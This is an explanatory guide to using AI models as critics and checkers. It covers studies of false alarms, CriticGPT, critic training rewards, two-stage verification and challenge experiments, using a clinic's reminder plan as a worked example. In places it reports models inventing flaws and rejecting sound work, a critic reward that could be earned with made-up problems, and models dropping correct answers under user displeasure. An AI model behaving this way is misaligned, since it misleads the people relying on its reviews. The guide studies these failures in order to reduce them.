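Both new prompts caused fewer false alarms than the prompt with a fix in all nine rows, and fewer than the verdict-only prompt in seven. The main exception is GPT-4o on MBPP, where the two-phase audit raised the false alarm rate from 36.3% to 51.7%.

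The verdict-only prompt never asked for a fix, so dropping that request can't explain why the new prompts did better than it did. Unlike the verdict-only prompt, the new prompts have the model write out an analysis before its verdict. The word "essential" may also have made the model more lenient in the two-phase audit.

The larger problem is that this study used only correct code, so the results can't show whether the new prompts improved the models' judgement or just made them approve more code. Testing the same prompts on the buggy programs from the 2026 study would show which.

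The baseline rates also differ between the two studies. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the correct HumanEval programs in the 2025 study and 26.2% in the 2026 study. These rates seem to depend on small details of the test, which is a reason to rely more on comparisons within a study.

The clinic's manager could adapt the two-phase audit by telling the model: "First list what a comparison needs in order to show that text messages reduce missed appointments. Then mark each item as met, not met or not stated." A careful model would mark "similar groups of patients" as met for the randomised study and not met for the volunteers. Listing the standards first also lets her reject a made-up requirement before the model applies it to her plan.

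### The same request to different models

*A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad, 2026) provides a small example of how much models differ. The study tested five models on 90 database queries about films, of which 75 contained a planted fault (such as a person who "likes to eat" a film) and 15 were correct. The prompt asked the model to explain each query and mention anything wrong it noticed. It named a few kinds of fault to look for but didn't presuppose that the query had one.

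| Model | Faulty queries flagged, of 75 | Correct queries flagged, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 51 (68%) | 7 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64 (85%) | 5 (33%) |
| o1-preview | 66 (88%) | 1 (7%) |
| DeepSeek reasoner (online version) | 67 (89%) | 0 |
| o3-mini | 58 (77%) | 0 |

DeepSeek-R1 70B found the fewest faults and raised the most false alarms. It was therefore worse at telling faulty queries from sound ones, and a different threshold wouldn't have fixed that. A flag from this model multiplies the odds of a fault by only about 1.5, compared with 13 for o1-preview.

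There were only fifteen correct queries, though. None of the differences in false alarms was statistically significant, and a model that flagged none of the fifteen could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 20%.

Some of the invented faults were absurd. A model might flag a word as misspelled and suggest the same spelling as the correction. Pusch and colleagues ignored these errors when they scored the models' summaries, because these errors were unlikely to mislead anyone.

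A model can also have a low false-alarm rate because it rarely finds any mistakes. On *CHAMP* (2024), an older test with competition maths problems, GPT-4 claimed to find a mistake in 190 of 270 error-free solutions and GPT-4 Turbo in 161. Several weaker models raised far fewer false alarms, but only because they hardly identified mistakes in the flawed solutions either.

### Training a critic

Developers can also train a model to criticise. The best-known early attempt is CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug. The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered program. They rated each critique overall and on whether it caught the bug, left out anything serious, or contained invented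 bugs or "nitpicks". The researchers trained a scoring model to predict the overall ratings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that scored well.

They also added a search step that works rather like a quota. In each round, it forces the model to quote another passage of the program and comment on it, even if the model would otherwise have stopped. The search then ranks 28 candidate critiques by

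*score* = *r* + *λn*

where *r* is the scoring model's rating, *n* is the number of comments, and *λ* is a setting that the researchers choose. A higher *λ* favours longer critiques. The four values they tried gave averages of about two, three, four and five comments.

Longer critiques covered more of the real problems but also contained more invented bugs and nitpicks. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, a summary for general readers, describes a setting that controls how aggressively the system looks for problems. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would be best.

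Without the search, CriticGPT caught more of the bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, and a larger share of its claims were correct. Changing the search setting couldn't achieve both gains. CriticGPT still produced many more invented bugs and nitpicks than human reviewers did, partly because the humans wrote fewer comments.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique in hand. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second reviewer rated only 6% of the "flawless" answers similarly poorly. But about three quarters of the problems CriticGPT reported were either wrong or too minor to matter much.

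### Later critics and their rewards

Training can reward a model for inventing flaws. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check mathematical proofs, list any problems and give each proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, they rewarded it only for matching experts' scores. The model could therefore earn the full reward when checking a flawed proof by giving the right score, even if it made up the problems.

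They then trained a second checker to judge whether the reported problems existed and justified the score, and multiplied the reward by its rating. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the second checker also measured this improvement, so some of it may come from the first model learning to write critiques that this checker rates highly. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) also has a model assess another model's critiques, as a step in producing training data.

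*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) takes a more direct approach, basing its training reward on a comparison of a critic's list of errors with an expert's. Errors the expert didn't find count against the critic, and the right answer for a correct proof is an empty list.

A critic can also be trained on the results of its criticism, by having another model revise its answers in response. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes early experiments of this kind with a small model and school maths problems. Rewarding the critic for corrected answers helped the other model fix more wrong answers, but did little to stop the criticism from making right answers wrong. Other rewards protected the right answers but did little to help fix wrong ones. The training in *ReCrit* (2026) targets changes in both directions, from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

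An ordinary user can't retrain a model, but can learn from these projects how not to judge a critic. If the manager trusts a model more each time it raises a problem, without checking whether the problem exists, she is using much the same standard as the first version of the proof checker's reward.

### Which remedies researchers have tested

Allowing the answer "no serious flaw found" is a sensible remedy for requests that presuppose a flaw, but it clearly isn't enough. All of Jin and Chen's prompts accepted a plain "yes", and Pusch and colleagues asked only about faults the model had noticed, yet some models still invented many. Neither study compared the same request with and without permission to report no flaw, so the separate effect of that permission is unknown. A stronger warning against false alarms can also suppress correct objections, as it did in the experiment with security weaknesses.

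*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system for olympiad problems that combines this permission with a ranking. A model looks for issues, "if any", and labels each one a critical error or a gap in the justification. The paper reports, without figures, that the model seldom misses critical errors, and that the errors it labels critical aren't always so but almost always need some revision. Such labels could help with trivial complaints and exaggerated concerns, but only if the model assigns them well.

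Researchers have tested quotas only indirectly, and none of these studies compared "Give five weaknesses" with "Give any weaknesses you find". When CriticGPT's search setting is adjusted to produce more comments, it finds more real problems but also invents more, so asking for fewer means missing some real ones. The case for dropping the number is still fairly strong, because the manager has no reason to think her plan has exactly five weaknesses.

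The evidence is mixed on whether dropping the request for a fix reduces false alarms. In the 2026 study, going from the second prompt to the fullest one raised false alarms by about 14 points or more for GPT-4o and Mistral in every collection, but lowered them for Llama. The two prompts also differ in when they ask for an explanation, so the request for a fix may not be the only cause. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which covers a platform for testing models on maths, includes a checking prompt that forbids the model to correct anything, but its instruction to "find and report all issues" still suggests that there are some.

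Requiring a quotation with each criticism is easy, but it doesn't rule out invented flaws. Every CriticGPT comment came with a quoted passage, and many of the comments were still wrong, because a model can quote a real line of code and then make a false claim about it. The researchers didn't test a version without quotations, which might have made more errors.

Jin and Chen propose a stricter rule, which they didn't test either. The model would have to quote the exact part of the requirement that the code violates and give an input on which the code fails. For the clinic, the model would have to quote the claim it disputes and name a fact that contradicts that claim. "The plan doesn't show that texts improve patients' health" would fail this rule, because the manager never claimed that they do.

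## Checking criticism before acting on it

An objection that quotes the disputed claim and names a contrary fact is easier to check, but someone still has to check it. A *two-stage procedure* first uses an attack request to collect possible flaws, then tries to confirm or refute each one in a separate check.

### What the second stage adds

In the invented example of 1,000 plans, 300 were flawed and 700 were sound. The attack request that lowered the threshold flagged 270 of the flawed plans and 350 of the sound ones. Suppose a check keeps 80% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones.

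| | Evaluation request | Attack request alone | Attack request, then check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans flagged, of 300 | 150 (50%) | 270 (90%) | 216 (72%) |
| Sound plans flagged, of 700 | 70 (10%) | 350 (50%) | 35 (5%) |
| Precision | 68% | 44% | 86% |
| Sensitivity, *d'* | 1.28 | 1.28 | 2.23 |

The two stages together find more flaws than the evaluation request and raise half as many false alarms. Changing the threshold could not achieve both. However, this requires 620 checks, which wrongly discard 54 real flaws. Of the plans left unflagged, 11% are flawed, compared with 8% after the attack request alone.

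*Ask Your AI to Refute You, Not to Review You* describes this approach and reports that only 5 of 29 possible defects survived checking in one run. This is one anecdote, and nobody established whether any of the other 24 were real. The attackers count a doubt they can't resolve against the work, while the checkers count it against the objection. The checkers' rule suits programs, where a checker can often reproduce a real defect. At the clinic, it would throw out "Patients may come to ignore texts", which nobody can confirm or refute yet, so the manager would do better to keep a third category for open questions.

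*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a larger attempt, in which AI agents spent 31 days looking for defects in security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard. Other agents tried to disprove each candidate and discarded about 135 of 171. The software's maintainers accepted several of the remaining candidates as real defects. But Agarwal worked out the totals afterwards and didn't test the procedure with any stage removed. A high discard rate can also mean the checkers are too harsh, and they unanimously rejected one candidate that later became a published vulnerability.

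### When the checker makes the same mistakes

The 86% depends on the checker rejecting most of the false flags. Suppose the checker shares the misconception behind some of them. It then keeps all of those, and still keeps 10% of the other false flags and 80% of the correct ones.

| False flags that rest on a shared mistake | False flags kept, of 350 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 86% |
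| 20% | 98 | 69% |
| 40% | 161 | 57% |
| 60% | 224 | 49% |

Once the checker shares about 78% of the mistakes, checking no longer improves precision, and it still loses the 54 real flaws.

Models share mistakes often enough to matter. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened substantially more often with accurate models and with models from the same developer. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked wrong answers to questions about medical images. They were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', even in a fresh conversation that didn't reveal which model had written them.

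Asking the same model again doesn't help much either. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review 114 pairs of hardware designs, each pair with one correct and one buggy design. Together they rejected correct designs 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. For each of three models, taking the majority of five answers left accuracy the same or slightly lower, because all five answers agreed on 93% to 94% of the designs. A vote among three models from different companies did about as well as the best single model.

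Agarwal's worst failure shows that agreement can be convincing even when it is wrong. Ten agents assigned to review a supposed weakness in OpenSSL, a widely used security library, all confirmed it. Another agent ran the software and found that the weakness didn't exist.

### From a failing test to a second opinion

Checks differ in how much they depend on someone's judgement. The table puts those that depend on it least at the top.

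| Check | Example for the clinic | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Failing test or counterexample | Send 200 test messages and count how many fail to arrive | The test measures the wrong thing |
| Recalculation | Work out whether chance could explain the gap | The sum is right but answers another question |
| Cited source | Open the study that an objection relies on | The study covers different patients |
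| Exact passage | Find the sentence on how patients came to get texts | The critic misreads it |
| Another model's opinion | Ask a second model whether the objection holds | It makes the same mistake |

### Testing the critic's own fix

Jin and Chen's *Fix-guided Verification Filter* tests a model's objection to a program. When the model rejects a program and supplies a corrected version, the filter runs both programs on the collection's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the task description. It then uses the results to judge the objection.

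| Original program | Proposed fix | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | The fix was unnecessary, so accept the program |
| Passes | Fails | The fix did damage, so accept the program |
| Fails | Passes | The fix repaired a real fault, so keep the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Go back to the collection's own tests and let the model judge again, at most twice, with the failed tests in view; if that settles nothing, keep the rejection |

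The next table gives averages over the five models, all using the prompt that asks for a verdict, an explanation and a fix.

| Collection | Correct programs rejected, before → after | Buggy programs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% → 16.3% | 3.7% → 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% → 28.9% | 4.4% → 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% → 24.0% | 14.5% → 16.5% |

The filter removed more than half of the false alarms and let through very few extra bugs. But it used the collections' own tests, which the correct programs pass, and someone with tests that good could run them without asking a model. The result is weaker evidence about programs with few tests, and Jin and Chen note that some of the QuixBugs tests are shallow. The remaining false alarms probably come largely from the extra tests, because GPT-4o can misread a requirement too.

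A test can fail even when the design works. Mahmud found that in six of the initial 120 pairs, the "buggy" design worked properly and failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six had accounted for half of the bugs the models seemed to miss. Counterexamples need checking too. *Colombo* (2026), which describes an automated research system, requires a counterexample to meet the claim's assumptions and contradict its conclusion. For example, a patient who got a text and still missed her appointment doesn't contradict the claim that texts halve the rate of missed appointments.

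The manager can apply the idea behind the filter by asking the model what the clinic should have done instead. If the model objects to the comparison in the sound version and proposes random assignment, she can drop the objection, because the clinic already did that. In the flawed version, the same proposal would change the study. Nobody has tested this check outside programming.

### Checking sums and sources with tools

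Skepthical, the reviewing system built by Zubeldia and colleagues, has tools that could also check a critic's objections.

In its mathematics module, one model picks out the central statements and plans how to check each. A model from another company then checks that the code matches the paper and that any equation the paper states without deriving has its standard form, since a consistent derivation can still start from a wrong equation. Algebra software tests the equalities, trying ten random sets of values where a formula has free symbols, and another program checks the units. A model combines the results into "pass", "fail" or "uncertain".

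In the numerics module, two models from different companies separately list the paper's numerical claims. Each claim must include the printed number and a quote of at least eight consecutive words from the paper. The module keeps only the claims on which both lists agree. A third model then reads the quoted passage, without seeing the first two models' answers, and reports the number in it. If that number also matches, ordinary code, not a model, does the arithmetic, such as adding up a table row.

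The citations module compares up to ten claims with the papers they cite and gives each claim one of five verdicts, from "supported" to "contradicted" or "unrelated". The model is instructed to use only the attached paper, not information from its training. A second pass looks for up to three more suspicious-looking claims.

The numerics module found 27 of the 36 numerical errors that Skepthical's reviews caught in the astrophysics papers, and the citations module found 11 of the 21 citation errors. The models that read the whole paper found the rest. The mathematics module contributed much less. Zubeldia and colleagues also used it to decide which mathematical flags on the clean papers were false, for every system they tested, so any mistake it makes could make Skepthical look more reliable and its competitors less so.

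The manager needs only a calculator for the objection that her gap could be chance. Across both groups, 9% of patients missed their appointment, so the standard error of the difference is

√[0.09 × 0.91 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)] ≈ 0.0128

The gap of 0.06 is about 4.7 times as large. This refutes the objection for both versions of the study, because the numbers are identical. The calculation can't show why the groups differ, so the volunteers are still a problem.

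### Passages and second opinions

Quoting the exact passage settles objections about what a text contains. If the plan states that patients volunteered, the manager can confirm the main objection in seconds, provided the plan describes the study correctly. Skepthical automatically discards some findings if the passage they quote isn't in the paper, which at least removes invented quotations.

A second model is the weakest check, though better prompt wording can improve it. Mahmud's standard format asked for the verdict before the reason. Reversing the order and telling the model to trace the design step by step raised accuracy by 11 to 16 percentage points for three of the models, mostly by reducing false alarms. When he tested the changes separately on those three, putting the reason first raised accuracy by 8 points on average, while telling the model to trace the design after giving its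 verdict lowered it by 1. A checker should therefore give its evidence before its verdict.

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* also has a model review the critic's list of errors before the system revises a proof. The system accepts a proof only after it passes five reviews. Mahmud's repeated answers suggest that five reviews by one model may be weaker evidence than five independent ones, though this may not hold for proofs.

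A checker may also find it harder to catch a capable critic's mistakes. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that stronger models' wrong solutions tend to be well organised and free of contradictions, so checkers accept them more often. The same is probably true of stronger models' wrong objections.

### Arguing with the critic

The manager could skip the separate check and write "Are you sure?" in the same conversation. This is quick, but the model may withdraw a good objection because she seems to doubt it.

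Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both effects of a challenge on four small open models. After each model answered a multiple-choice question, the user wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could reply freely up to a limit before it gave a final answer. The *cave rate*, *k*, is the share of right answers that the model abandoned, and the *correction rate*, *c*, is the share of wrong answers that it corrected. The table shows some of the results.

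| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Right at first | Cave rate | Correction rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC (science questions) | 1,024 | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

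When allowed a full reply, both Qwen models corrected far more of their mistakes, while how often they caved changed much less. Demanding a one-line answer to "Are you sure?" therefore removes most of the benefit. The losses for Qwen3-4B and OLMo-2 were small enough to be due to chance.

If *a* is the share of answers that were right at first, a challenge changes accuracy by

Δ = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

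A challenge is most useful against a model that is often wrong. It helps when the model's accuracy, *a*, is below the break-even point, *c*/(*c* + *k*). This is true of Qwen3-4B with full replies on MMLU, where its accuracy is 66% and the break-even point is 76%. OLMo-2's accuracy on the science questions is 77%, just above its break-even point of 74%.

For a critic, *a* is its precision. The attack request in the invented example has a precision of 44%, well below the break-even point of 76%. If the critic responded like Qwen3-4B, challenging all 620 flags would remove about 151 false ones and 37 correct ones. Precision would rise to 54%, still far below the 86% from the separate check. The rule also gives equal weight to losing a correct objection and keeping a false one. If losing a correct objection does three times as much harm, the break-even point falls to 51%.

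These rates come from models with at most 8 billion parameters answering multiple-choice questions, so they are a poor guide to how a current model would defend its criticism of a plan. Lee also tried only one challenge, which included no reason.

Withdrawing an objection is a *correction* if a fact or a flaw in its reasoning defeats it, and *sycophancy* if the model withdraws it because the user is displeased. Random assignment, for example, is a reason to withdraw the objection about self-selection. If the manager replies only "I've worked hard on this and I think you're wrong", that gives the model no new information about the study, so withdrawing the objection would be sycophancy even if the objection happened to be wrong.

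An apology doesn't show which of these happened. On MMLU, OLMo-2 opened about 80% of its full replies by conceding to the user, but abandoned only about 20% of its right answers. The manager can ask which fact changed the model's answer. A better test is to add that fact to the plan, open a new conversation and ask about the objection again without saying which answer she wants. If the objection doesn't return, the fact was probably enough to answer it.

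*Cross-Context Review* (2026) gives some direct support for starting a new conversation. A review in a new session did better than a repeated review in the session that had produced the work. The repeated review showed no clear gain over a single one. The new-session and repeated reviews used different languages, which may explain part of the difference. A new conversation removes the pressure of the earlier exchange, but the model can still make mistakes that it would make without that pressure.

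### Value judgements and forecasts

Some objections combine a factual claim with a value judgment. "Texts are too impersonal for a clinic" assumes that patients will find texts impersonal, which the manager can check by asking 50 patients. But the clinic has to decide whether a warmer service is worth more missed appointments, because no survey or calculation can settle that. The manager can use a model to explain what the clinic would give up with each choice.

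If a model predicts that patients will ignore texts within a year, she can ask for the evidence and check it, but she can't yet check the outcome. She can write down what result would show that the prediction came true, such as a missed-appointment rate above 10% among patients who have had at least five texts, and look again in a year. Until then, if a checker marks the forecast "confirmed", that means only that it is plausible.

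### A complete sequence for the clinic

Suppose the manager has the flawed version of the study and doesn't know what is wrong with it.

1. She writes down the facts, including how each patient came to get a text or a call, and leaves out her own opinion.

2. She opens a new conversation, pastes in the plan and writes: "Give the strongest case that these figures don't support switching to texts. Also check how patients ended up in each group, whether chance could explain the gap, and which costs are missing. For each objection, quote the sentence it concerns and name a fact that would show the objection to be wrong. If a check finds no problem, say so."

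3. For each objection, she opens another conversation, preferably with a different company's model, and writes: "Here are a plan and a claim about it. First set out the evidence for and against the claim, and redo any calculation it depends on. Then answer 'confirmed', 'refuted' or 'can't tell', and name the fact that would settle it."

4. She looks up the deciding facts herself, in the appointment records, the patient list or the cited source.

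5. She makes a control by repairing the fault that an objection names and changing nothing else. Here she replaces "patients volunteered for texts" with "the clinic assigned patients to texts or calls at random", which gives the sound version. She repeats steps 2 and 3 on it, and also puts the original objections to the checker.

6. She asks herself which of the remaining objections would change her decision.

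The table gives invented results.

| Objection | Her plan | Control | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients chose their own reminder | Confirmed | Refuted | Runs a randomised comparison before switching |
| Chance could explain the gap | Refuted | Refuted | Drops it |
| Some patients have no mobile phone | Can't tell | Can't tell | Counts them in the records |
| Patients may come to ignore texts | Can't tell | Can't tell | Measures it after any launch |

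The control shows whether the model's verdict depends on the fault. If the model had "confirmed" that patients chose their own reminder in both versions, its verdict would be worthless, and she would have to rely on the sentence in her plan. If she had started with the sound version, she could have made the control by adding the volunteers and checking whether the model reported the flaw. Both kinds of control test only for a flaw that somebody has named.

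The steps have unequal support.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Leaving out her opinion | Experiments on feedback and agreement |
| Naming the checks | Experiments on research papers, with planted errors |
| Asking for a fact that would refute each objection | Suggested by Jin and Chen's advice to ask for a counterexample; untested |
| Using a new conversation | One comparison that also changed the language of the review |
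| Using a different company's model | Evidence that models share mistakes; Mahmud found at most a small gain from combining companies |
| Asking for evidence before the verdict | Mahmud's experiment on hardware designs |
| Allowing "can't tell" | Practice |
| Running a control | Researchers use matched pairs to test models; its use on a single plan is untested |

Nobody has tested the whole sequence. For a decision as small as the clinic's, steps 1, 2 and 4 may be enough, since the manager can look up the most important fact herself.
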